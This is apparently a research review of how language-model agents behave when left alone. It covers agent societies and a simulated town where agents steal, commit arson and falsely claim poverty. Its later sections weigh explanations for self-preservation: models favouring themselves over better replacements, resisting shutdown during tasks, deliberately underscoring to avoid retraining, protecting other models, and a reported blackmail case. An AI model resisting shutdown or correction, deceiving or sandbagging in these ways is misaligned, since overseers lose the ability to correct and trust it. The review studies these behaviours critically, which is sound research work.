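In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) studied agents in a setting with no food or danger. He told each agent in its prompt that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. The agent could store notes and message a human operator, who usually wrote only in reply. At the end of each cycle, it wrote a message to itself, which became the input for the next cycle. Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run.

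In seven of the 18 runs, the agents gave themselves projects. One agent, running on OpenAI's o3, designed a search algorithm based on ant trails, wrote a program it could not run, and found four bugs by working through the code in text. In four runs, the agents experimented on themselves. A Gemini agent predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it started by rereading its notes. The agents in the other seven runs mostly wrote philosophy about their own nature.

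The choice depended heavily on the model. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 became projects and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 became philosophy, while Grok 4 produced one run of each kind. Part of this consistency may come from the settings, because Szeider ran the models with little or no randomness, which makes a model produce its most likely continuation nearly every time. The prompt also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it that it existed in cycles, which encourages both projects and reflections on existence.

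No agent tried to continue beyond its session or asked for more abilities. This is weak evidence against a general drive to survive in these models, because the agents had no tool for copying themselves and, unlike models in some safety tests, were not threatened with replacement. The most they could have done was ask the operator for more time.

Developers can also make choosing a task an explicit step, as in the Minecraft agent Voyager. The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) also sets its own tasks, but it receives messages and feedback from a user. An agent designed this way sets goals because it is built to, though its choice of a particular goal may be spontaneous.

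### How a group settles on a name

A group of agents can develop a preference that its members do not show when tested alone. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied this in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, using a naming game for 24 agents. The program repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent can see its last five games. The prompt sets the goal of collecting points but does not mention a wider group, and nothing rewards the group for agreeing.

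With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using the same letter by round 15. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed on a letter. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents repeated a letter after a match 99.4 per cent of the time and switched after a mismatch 97.3 per cent of the time. A letter that becomes more common by chance therefore produces more matches and becomes more common still, much as the short tube in a slime mould carries a growing share of the flow.

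The winner is not purely a matter of luck, however. On their first turn, Llama 3.1 agents chose Q and M about equally often, but by the third turn 56 per cent chose M. The preference appears only after certain histories:

- **M, then Q, with no match either time:** the agent went back to M in 84.8 per cent of cases.
- **Q, then M, with no match either time:** the agent went back to Q in 45.1 per cent of cases.

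If the agents treated the letters as interchangeable, these two figures would be equal. The difference grows over further games, and the group usually settles on M. Testing single agents on their first choice would have missed this bias.

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always played the letter the group had not adopted. The share of these agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2 per cent with Llama 3 (one agent among 48) to 67 per cent with Llama 2, and it was higher when the established letter was the one groups tended to prefer. A comparable experiment with people found a threshold of about 25 per cent.

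Agents can also coordinate when evaluators have tried to isolate them from one another, as the evaluation organisation METR found in August 2026.

### Where an agent's character comes from

Takata and colleagues tested whether identical agents would become different from one another. They placed ten Llama 2 agents on a grid and gave them no personality, memory or task. Each agent could exchange messages with others up to five cells away and summarised its situation at every step. Neighbours were soon discussing things that did not exist, including a cave and a hidden treasure. The hashtag "#cooperation" began with one agent and spread to others in its group.

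At the start, nine of the ten agents had the same type on the Myers–Briggs personality questionnaire. After 100 steps, the group included five types. The questionnaire probably exaggerates the change, because the agents began near the middle of three of its four scales, where a few different answers could change an agent's type. But in further runs, fewer types appeared when agents could not exchange messages, which suggests that conversation contributed to the change.

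All ten agents used one model with the same parameters, so any lasting difference between them had to be in the text each received, such as its position, its messages and its own summaries. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of such text. They gave agents fixed personas and let them write their own memories, then swapped either the persona or the memory with that of a strongly authoritarian agent. Either swap moved an agent's answers on personality tests about 60 per cent of the way towards the other agent's, and memory had a slightly larger effect. All twenty pairings included the same authoritarian agent, so the relative effects of persona and memory could differ with a less extreme character.

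The swaps were part of a study of what 50 such agents do when they have no task and can communicate through a public feed, private messages and group chats. Researchers usually run a simulated society once, which makes it hard to tell a regular pattern from an accident. Alisch and colleagues ran theirs ten times from the same starting point. Every time, the agents contacted many others at first and then kept only a few lasting partners. In any given hour, 57 per cent of the newer pairs in contact stopped communicating, and only 1.4 per cent of silent pairs resumed. Of the pairs that had been in contact for seven hours in a row, 81 per cent continued.

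Some of the same pairs formed repeatedly across the ten runs. As a null model, the researchers shuffled the partnerships while keeping each agent's number of lasting partners the same. Pairs that formed in at least five runs were 2.7 times as common as in the shuffled version, so differences in how sociable the agents were cannot fully explain them. The tone of the first two hours slightly predicted which pairs would last, but similarity in personality did not. When both agents expressed similar and unusually strong traits, their hourly chance of becoming a lasting pair rose from 4.2 to about 5.5 per cent. The repeated pairings have so far appeared with only one combination of model and personas, so they may not be typical of agent societies.

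### A town where agents can vote, steal and die

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five versions of a simulated town for 15 days, each with ten agents. The town had more than 40 locations, live news and over 120 tools, including ones for voting, blogging, punching, stealing and arson. Agents lost energy constantly and needed credits to recharge. Four of the towns each ran on a single model, and the fifth mixed all four models. Roles and starting conditions were the same in every town, and the rules prohibited violence, theft and arson.

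| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead after about 4 days) | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 |

The crime totals come from *Emergence World*, a web page by Emergence AI, the company behind the platform. Akkil and colleagues' breakdown by agent adds up to a different total for the mixed town, 237 crimes, so the exact numbers are uncertain. They ran each version several times and report consistent overall outcomes.

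According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (September 2026), the researchers think the models turned to crime because they had plenty of time to develop distinct personalities. That explanation does not fit the Grok town, where the first punch came within hours and five of the ten agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day.

The prompt is a more obvious influence. In it, the designers warned agents "YOU WILL DIE" if their energy reached zero, and told them their "ultimate goal" was to "live, explore, thrive, excel, evolve and find fulfillment". They listed punching and intimidation among the ways to gain influence, but warned that violence was criminal. They also instructed the conflict mediator agent to "manufacture productive conflict". Survival was therefore a stated goal, and the designers had suggested some of the violence.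 The prompts cannot explain why the towns turned out so differently, though, because every town used the same ones.

Agents with a stated goal of living did not always survive. The GPT-5-mini agents died because they did not take the actions needed to stay alive. Emergence AI also describes an agent that cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

The count of crimes left out some self-preserving behaviour. In the Claude town, the researchers checked agents' messages against the credit records and confirmed 18 false claims of poverty. Typically, an agent asked for a credit when it still had some. Credits buy energy, so these lies could help an agent stay alive. The researchers counted a claim sent to five neighbours as five claims, so there were far fewer than 18 separate episodes.

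Akkil and colleagues also argue that agents adopt the norms of those around them. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions in their own town but only 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. However, the mixed town had only three Grok agents, in three of the ten roles, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of their neighbours. Claude agents committed no violations in their own town and three in the mixed one. All three were by one agent, which threatened and twice robbed a Gemini agent that had burned down its home. Three acts of retaliation are weak evidence that the agent had adopted its neighbours' norms.

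No town gained a new member, although agents could create one if 70 per cent voted for it. Agents in the mixed town passed such a proposal and published a welcome letter, but the newcomer never appeared. In Masumori and Ikegami's world, where an agent could reproduce by choosing one word from a list of six, the population grew exponentially. The models and resource requirements differed, but the contrast suggests that how often agents reproduce depends heavily on how easy the designer makes it.

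## Why language models favour their own continuation in tests

In a simulated town, survival is one concern among many. Some experiments isolate it by telling a model that someone plans to switch it off or replace it, then recording what the model recommends or does. Many models favour their own continuation. This has at least four possible explanations, which lead to different predictions.

### Four possible causes

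A model may be imitating human writing, which includes many stories about computers that resist being switched off. If so, changing its pretraining data should change how it behaves.

The model may also try to stay on because it reasons that it has to be running to finish its task. If that is the reason, it should resist a shutdown that interrupts the task but accept one that comes afterwards.

Role-playing could produce much the same behaviour. If a prompt begins by telling the model that it is a company's current system, the model may argue for that system because it has been given that role. If so, it should argue for whichever side the prompt assigns, even when its own continuation is not at stake.

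A model may also resist shutdown because its instructions conflict. For example, a user might ask it to solve ten problems and also to allow a shutdown after the third, without saying which request matters more. If this is the cause, the resistance should disappear once the user says which takes priority.

More than one of these explanations can be true. Imitation would explain where a tendency came from, while the others would explain what triggers it in a particular test. Conflicting instructions and means-end reasoning are especially hard to separate, because a model that resists being stopped so that it can finish its task must also have treated the task as more important than the order to stop.

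### The same decision from both sides

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models whether an organisation should replace one AI system with another. Each model faced every decision twice with the same performance scores, once as the deployed system and once as its proposed replacement. The replacement scored up to 5 percentage points better on average. The researchers generated 1,000 scenarios with varied wording in areas such as finance, coding and healthcare.

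In one scenario, the deployed system scored 75.7, 60.7 and 80.6 per cent on three tests, and the replacement scored 84.4, 61.6 and 85.8. In the role of the deployed system, the model gpt-oss-20b recommended keeping itself because the replacement might fit less well with the company's safety and audit arrangements, which the prompt had not mentioned. In the role of the replacement, it recommended the switch.

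The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios with this pair of answers:

rate = (scenarios with "keep" as the deployed system and "replace" as the replacement) / (all scenarios)

A model that ignores its role and judges consistently scores zero. If a model instead recommends replacement with probability *p* in either role, and its two answers are independent, its score is *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25 per cent. Twenty of the 23 models scored above that, so random inconsistency cannot explain their results. Thirteen scored above 40 per cent. Scores ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for grok-4-fast without reasoning.

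For some models, the researchers also published all four combinations of answers. The figures below are percentages of scenarios and differ slightly from the main results.

| Model | Favours itself in both roles | Favours the other system in both roles | Replace in both roles | Keep in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grok-4-fast, no reasoning | 77.0 | 0.0 | 22.8 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, ordinary version | 76.6 | 0.1 | 22.5 | 0.8 |
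| gpt-oss-20b | 54.8 | 0.9 | 41.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 33.2 | 1.0 | 63.3 | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.7 | 23.7 | 66.3 | 6.3 |

Claude had a low self-preservation rate, but its role still affected its answers. Its recommendation changed with its role in 27 per cent of scenarios, mostly against the system it was playing. In a separate test with real benchmark results, it agreed to let nearly any competitor replace it, including some with lower scores. Migliarini and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made it too deferential. A low self-preservation rate is therefore not enough to show good judgement.

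### What raises and lowers the rate

The rate was highest when the replacement was only slightly better and fell as its advantage grew. A preference can most easily affect the answer when the improvement is small, because the drawbacks of switching could reasonably outweigh it.

Longer reasoning also lowered the rate. The ordinary version of Qwen3-30B scored 76.6 per cent, compared with 33.2 per cent for the version trained to reason at length. The two versions also differ in their training, so gpt-oss-20b, which has an adjustable reasoning setting, gives a cleaner comparison. Its rate was 69.8 per cent on low, 54.8 on medium and 37.9 on high.

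Reasoning may help a model notice that its two possible answers would be inconsistent, or that it is in a test. To check for the second effect, the researchers took two models and suppressed the internal signal associated with recognising a test. Neither model's rate rose, which is evidence that they were not hiding a stronger preference.

The researchers then added single statements to the prompt for both versions of Qwen3-30B.

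| Added statement | Ordinary version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| A competitor will answer too | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| Put the company's interests above your own | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

The reasoning version's results had a standard deviation of about 15 points between runs, so the left-hand column is more reliable. Migliarini and colleagues interpreted the figures for the competitor and the fine-tuned version as a sign that models resist a break in identity. Real product families showed a similar pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its own successor in 89 per cent of trials but accepted Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also scored higher than it did, in only 27 per cent.

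Lower risk is a more ordinary explanation for part of this preference. A fine-tuned version of the current system is likely to work with the company's existing software, and a human manager with no stake in the choice might also be more willing to approve it.

The statement about the company's interests had a much larger effect than the one about identity. The original prompt did not specify whose interests the model should serve, so some of the apparent self-preservation came from an unclear instruction. But even after the researchers specified this, the ordinary version still favoured itself in nearly half of the scenarios.

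A serious reason to switch did not reliably reduce the models' preference for their own continuation either. In another version of the test, the deployed system was known to produce malicious or vulnerable code more often than its replacement. Three of the six models tested favoured their own continuation less often than before, and three did so more often.

### Survival or advocacy

To find out which role was distorting the answers, Migliarini and colleagues had the same model compare the two systems as a neutral judge, playing neither role. In the ordinary version of Qwen3-30B, the judge agreed with the replacement's recommendation in about 87 per cent of scenarios and with the deployed system's in 32 per cent. For gpt-oss-20b, the figures were 81 and 51 per cent. The researchers conclude that the inconsistency comes mainly from the deployed system resisting replacement, not from the replacement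 promoting itself.

The comparison shows that models in the deployed role were more reluctant to be replaced than an outsider would be to replace them. It doesn't show that this reluctance came from a preference for survival. The replacement was always better on average, so arguing for it and judging the scores fairly usually lead to the same answer. A model that simply argued for whichever system it was assigned would therefore look biased when defending the weaker one and impartial when promoting the stronger one, which is the pattern the researchers found.

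The wording of the prompts also encouraged advocacy. Some prompts required the model to speak as the system described, and one included the question "Should we fight to retain it?" In a published example, the model acknowledged in its reasoning that the new system appeared better on all four tests, then listed points to mention "to argue for retention". The model seems to have been preparing a case, although a system that wanted to survive would do the same.

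It is also unclear what would survive, because the same language model plays both roles and its answers do not affect whether it keeps running. In both roles, the model favours whichever system the prompt calls "you".

Comparing the model with a neutral judge cannot separate the two explanations, because the judge has neither a stake in the outcome nor a side to argue. A better control would give the model a side but no stake, for instance by asking it to represent another company's system. If it favoured its client as often as it had favoured itself, advocacy would be enough to explain the result. If it became neutral, survival would be a better explanation. Until someone runs such a test, advocacy is the simpler explanation, because it requires only that the model can play a part described in the prompt.

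Models can learn from examples to argue for their own continuation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on single answers in which an AI system explained why its continued operation mattered. Another model then questioned them in 36 new scenarios, for up to eight turns each. The trained models argued against shutdown or replacement by pointing to losses such as unfinished work. The effect was strongest after training on rewritten answers that gave the system a personal stake. In one conversation that scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, the model argued openly for itself but neither refused nor deceived anyone.

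### How the behaviour changes during training

All of these tests used finished models, apart from the ones that researchers had trained to argue. Alparslan and colleagues followed the reasoning version of OLMo-3-7B through its training, using copies its developers had released from many stages. The researchers gave 16 of these copies the same 76 tasks. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1 for signs of instrumental goals, and the researchers counted answers that scored at least 0.5. The tasks covered six behaviours, including evading shutdown, deception and hacking, so the rates cover much more than self-preservation.

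The model had first learned from example answers. It then had preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones. It also had reinforcement learning with rewards based on checks a program can run, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash also scored every answer as a second judge.

| Stage | Rate | 95% confidence interval | Agreement between judges |
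|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training and reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% | 75.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% | 64.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% | 55.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% | 77.6% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% | 88.2% |

The intervals for the starting and final models overlap, but both models answered the same tasks, so we can compare them task by task. The starting model showed the behaviour on thirteen tasks where the final model did not, and the reverse happened on three. If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2 per cent of the time. In a larger model from the same family, the rate also fell, from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent.

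The judges are a bigger problem. Average agreement between GPT-4o and Gemini was 68.75 per cent. A judge that gave every answer a low score would agree with GPT-4o whenever GPT-4o also gave a low score, which was 75.0 per cent of the time at the start, 53.9 at the peak and 88.2 at the end. These figures almost exactly match the observed agreement. At the start and end, the average difference between the judges' scores also equals GPT-4o's average score. The obvious explanation is that Gemini scored nearly every answer at or near zero, either because it found no problem or because the scoring failed. The rise and fall therefore depend on GPT-4o's scores alone.

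If the pattern is real, it is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning steadily strengthens means-end reasoning about survival. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewarding a model for solving well-defined problems may narrow its answers to the kinds of reasoning that earn rewards. They add that the final model might still have the tendency to reason about survival in this way and only express it less often.

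The study began after pretraining, so it cannot show how much of the behaviour came from imitation. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this more directly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying the amount of text about AI behaviour in the training data. More text about misbehaving AI led to more misbehaviour, while extra text about well-behaved AI cut the misbehaviour score from 45 to 9 per cent. Post-training weakened these effects but did not eliminate them.

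This study is the best causal evidence for imitation, because the researchers changed the text given to the models and measured the result. But it concerns misbehaviour in general rather than self-preservation in particular, and the models were small.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its own model, Claude 4. In an earlier test set in a fictional company, the model had taken harmful steps to avoid being shut down. Anthropic considered whether training had accidentally encouraged this, whether the model had generalised badly from other training, or whether safety training had left a gap in which the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining. The company now thinks the gap was largely responsible. It traces the behaviour to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces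 Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives*.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that fictional stories about AI systems behaving admirably improved Claude's behaviour in tests that did not resemble the stories. This fits the imitation account, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment by Tice and colleagues, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause.

### Shutdown during a task

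In several experiments, models have acted to avoid being shut down before they finish a task, sometimes after being told to allow the shutdown. In the best-known experiment, by Palisade Research, a model works through a series of maths problems and learns partway through that it will be shut down if it asks for the next one.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda argue in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that unclear priorities explain the result. They ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times for each set of instructions. They counted the model as complying only if it immediately asked for the next problem, so even a brief look around first was classed as non-compliance.

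| Instructions and timing | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| As above, and told that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Asked to shut down after finishing the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run that used the clarified instructions, and in every run where the shutdown came after the task. Even with zero failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3 per cent.

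The clarified instructions also told the model to keep asking for problems after the shutdown notice, so some of the improvement may come from explaining how to comply. The version with the shutdown after the task is more informative because it kept the original instructions and removed only the conflict. The models stopped without trouble, whereas a general drive to survive should have caused at least some resistance in that version.

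A commenter on the post objected that a model that obeys a clear order may still have a reason to stay on. It may recognise that staying on would help with its task but give more weight to the order. Nanda replied that this is narrow means-end reasoning that depends on the present task, and that the experiment gives no evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation. The commenter saw no real difference, since the same reasoning would apply to many other tasks. Both positions fit the results. They differ on how far such reasoning will spread as models take on longer work, and a test with a few maths problems cannot settle that question.

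A later study found the same sensitivity to wording. Gerson and Aditya, in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, describe a test whose instructions said that scoring above 50 per cent in arithmetic would prevent a model's deployment and lead to retraining. DeepSeek R1 could score nearly 100 per cent but scored 50 per cent or less in about 60 per cent of runs. Its reasoning suggested that it had interpreted the task as a request from the user for a low score. When the researchers revised the instructions, its rate of low scores fell to 4.2 per cent, and o3's fell from 31.6 per cent to zero. The revision also moved the warning to a less prominent place and marked it as not meant for models, so the rates may have fallen partly because the threat was easier to ignore.

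### What remained after clarification

Clearer instructions have not removed all resistance to shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews a larger study by Palisade's Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who tested thirteen models. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent in o3 and zero in GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs when the researchers explained that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and in 2 per cent when they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

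Google DeepMind's team tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own version of the test and confirmed that they worked less well than the team's own prompts. So Grok 4's resistance may partly reflect the particular wording. It is harder to explain in this way why the models Palisade tested resisted more often, as TRT World reports, when told that they would never run again. A permanent shutdown interrupts the current task no more than a temporary one that also prevents its completion. The extra resistance could come from imitation, since the phrase sounds like a death threat, or from a preference for survival. In Google DeepMind's test, however, telling models that they would be wiped made no difference.

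Thorstad considers the remaining evidence limited because it comes from one task, involves no serious harm and depends largely on one of thirteen models. Chin adds that researchers in this field have often removed every acceptable way out of a situation, or mentioned an imminent shutdown to provoke a rare behaviour. Such tests can show that a model is capable of resisting, but they provide little evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary use.

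### Protecting other models

Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that researchers at two Californian universities tested seven models, and all of them sometimes acted to prevent another model from being shut down, though no one had asked them to. Dawn Song, who led the research, said the mechanism is unknown. The team's possible explanations include role-playing, patterns from training data and an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training.

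These results are hard to explain by each model's drive to survive. Protecting another model does not keep the protector running, and the prompts did not stress the importance of completing a task. Gemini 3 Pro also resisted its own shutdown in 31 per cent of trials when another model was present but in only 1 per cent when it was alone, a larger difference than we would expect from a fixed drive to survive.

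*Peer preservation in LLMs* describes a 2026 replication that confirmed the effect in five models. In four models, the researchers also replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would lose their job, and found no significant difference. Loyalty among AI systems is therefore an unlikely cause, and the result fits better with imitation of how people treat colleagues or a general reluctance to cause harm. Longer reasoning increased the behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, so the effect of reasoning in the role-reversal test does not hold for every model or situation.

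### How well each cause fits

| Cause | Best evidence for it | What it does not explain | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human writing | Changing the text used in pretraining changed how often models misbehaved | Why models that read similar text behave so differently | Good as an origin, weak for predicting a particular test |
| Means-end reasoning | Models stopped readily once their task was complete | Protection of other models; role reversals in which no task depends on survival | Good for shutdown during a task, weak elsewhere |
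| Arguing for an assigned role | Recommendations changed with the role while the scores stayed the same | Resistance in tests that give the model no side to argue | Plausible for role reversal, but nobody has tested it separately |
| Conflicting instructions | Clear priorities removed all or most resistance in nearly every model | Grok 4's remaining resistance; Qwen3-30B's continued preference for itself | Strong for shutdown during a task, partial for role reversal |

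Conflicting instructions are the best-supported explanation because when researchers changed the instructions directly, the behaviour changed immediately, in several models and two settings. They also work together with means-end reasoning, since an unclear instruction leaves the model free to put its task first, and the model then has a reason to resist shutdown because staying on helps it finish the task.

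All of the results can be explained without a general drive to survive, although a weak one could be hidden among the other causes. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rated self-preservation as "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability that models have the tendency. None of the studies did well on whether its results would hold outside the experiment.

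## How to tell a system's own goal from an observer's interpretation

Researchers can agree on everything a model did in a shutdown test and still disagree about whether it had a goal of its own. People have similar disagreements about bacteria and thermostats. Experiments can settle part of the question by showing how well a goal accounts for what a system does. The rest depends on what makes a goal the system's own and not just an observer's interpretation.

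### The intentional stance

Someone playing chess against a computer cannot follow its calculations, but can often predict its next move by asking what a player who wanted to win would do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. It means treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals, then working out what it would sensibly do. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) explains that, in Dennett's view, we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

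Treating a system as if it had a goal is most useful when its mechanism is too complicated to follow. It helps a lot with a chess program but hardly at all with a thermostat, whose lever and gas tap are easy to understand. But a goal can also fit a system by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Assuming the rock wants to stop the water correctly predicts what it will do as long as nobody changes the pipe.

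### Disturbing the system

A simple way to look for such accidents is to disturb the system:

1. Name the end state that the system is supposed to be aiming for.
2. Start the system from several different places, or push it off course.
3. Block its usual route and leave another one open.
4. Check whether it still reaches the same end.

A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from any side, so varying the starting point is by itself a weak test of whether a system has its own goal. Blocking the route is a harder test, because the marble will not roll uphill to get around a ridge.

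*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this kind on an agent that used GPT-OSS-20B. The agent saw a text map of a grid and had to reach a goal square, one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells and from open floors to mazes. The researchers then reflected or rotated each grid, flipped it along its diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the agent's performance. An agent with a habit such as "go right", like the Llama 2 agents that favoured "x+1", should have done worse on some of the altered grids.

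The agent made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Failure in a test like this is hard to interpret, because the agent may have the goal but lack the ability to achieve it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues that separates the two. It measures an agent's abilities in a controlled setting, calculates the best result those abilities allow, and compares this with what the agent achieves. If an agent can pick up a key whenever asked, but often leaves it behind when a longer task requires it, the agent does not lack the ability.

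### Changing the consequences

Kenton and colleagues propose a stricter test, defining agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. The rock fails because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. There is cheese in the right-hand square 90 per cent of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose in 75 per cent of trials and slips the opposite way in the rest. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 per cent. If it chooses left, its chance is 30 per cent. An experimenter could then test the mouse as follows:

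1. Repeat the trial until the mouse's choices settle. A mouse that is after the cheese should choose right.
2. Make the ice worse, so that the mouse slips the opposite way 75 per cent of the time. Choosing left now gives the 70 per cent chance.
3. Let the mouse learn from more trials and see whether it switches to left.
4. Restore the original ice, move the cheese to the left-hand square in most trials, and check for a switch again.
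5. Hand out the cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up, and vary the ice once more. If the mouse no longer responds to the ice, its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese.

The final step is to separate an instrumental goal from the goal it serves. Google DeepMind did something similar in its shutdown tests by scheduling the shutdown for after the task, so that staying on no longer helped the models finish it.

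Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on how much of its history we include. If someone replaces a thermostat's heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold, so it is not an agent by this definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most programs trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts when actions have new consequences but the finished program generally does not.

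A language model's parameters are fixed once training ends, but its behaviour also depends on the text it receives. If that text describes new consequences, the model may change what it does without further training, and would then pass the test on its own.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It is how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming it has a goal than by guessing at random.

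To calculate it, we choose a possible goal and give each action *a* a value, *U*(*a*), according to how well it serves that goal. An agent with this goal should take action *a* with probability

*p*(*a*) = exp(*βU*(*a*)) / (sum of exp(*βU*) over all available actions)

where *β* is how reliably the agent acts on the goal. At *β* = 0 it chooses at random, and as *β* grows it almost always takes the best action. The measure is then

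MEG = the largest average of [ln *p*(*a*) − ln(1/*n*)] for any *β*

The average covers the actions the system actually took. The system had *n* actions to choose from, so a random guess is correct with probability 1/*n*.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and can tell which side the cheese is on. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best fit is *β* = ln 2, which gives the move towards the cheese a probability of 2/(2 + 0.5), or 0.8. The average of ln *p* is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. For random guessing, the average is ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19.

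| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because the cheese predicts both mice's movements equally well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving the score a negative sign for avoidance if the difference matters.

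Goals that are easy to reach yield low scores. In another experiment, the researchers enlarged the target area on a small grid from one square to four, and the score of an agent that played perfectly fell. More ways of moving would have reached the larger target, so success was weaker evidence of a goal.

The measure also depends on which goals we consider. If we allow goals such as "make exactly these moves", any system that always does the same thing gets the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little. A more useful target would be something the text affects, such as whether a program runs.

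The measure also cannot always distinguish a final goal from a means to it. If an agent's actions affect a later outcome only through an intermediate state, the agent must score at least as high for the intermediate state as for the outcome. For example, an agent that could finish its work only by keeping a server running would score at least as high for keeping the server running as for finishing the work. Breaking the connection between the two, as Kenton and colleagues do, can show which one the agent is pursuing.

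### Running a null model

Beating random guessing is often weak evidence of a goal. Suppose the cheese is on the right in 90 per cent of trials and a mouse always turns right. Because it usually goes towards the cheese, it scores 0.37 for wanting cheese. But the rule "always turn right" predicts every move and scores 0.69. The mouse has shown only a habit, and the experimenter would have to move the cheese to find out whether it had a goal.

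A good null model matches the system as closely as possible but lacks the supposed ability. The experimenter measures both in the same way, and only the difference between them counts as evidence for the ability. In the sorting study, for example, much of the apparent clustering also appeared when all the numbers followed one rule and differed only in their labels.

Arghal and colleagues used a similar comparison to test whether objects that look like goals distract an agent. They placed a key on some grids that had no door to unlock. The agent still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. Random mistakes would do so about half the time, because every move on an open grid takes the agent one step closer to the key or one step further away.

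Another experiment compared grids that had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, with identical grids without the key. The agent picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs, whereas an agent that ignored keys and had no preference between sides would have taken that route about half the time. The tested agent reached the goal slightly less often with the key present (71 per cent of runs) than without it (76 per cent). Games and stories often reward picking up keys, so this may be another case of a model repeating a familiar pattern.

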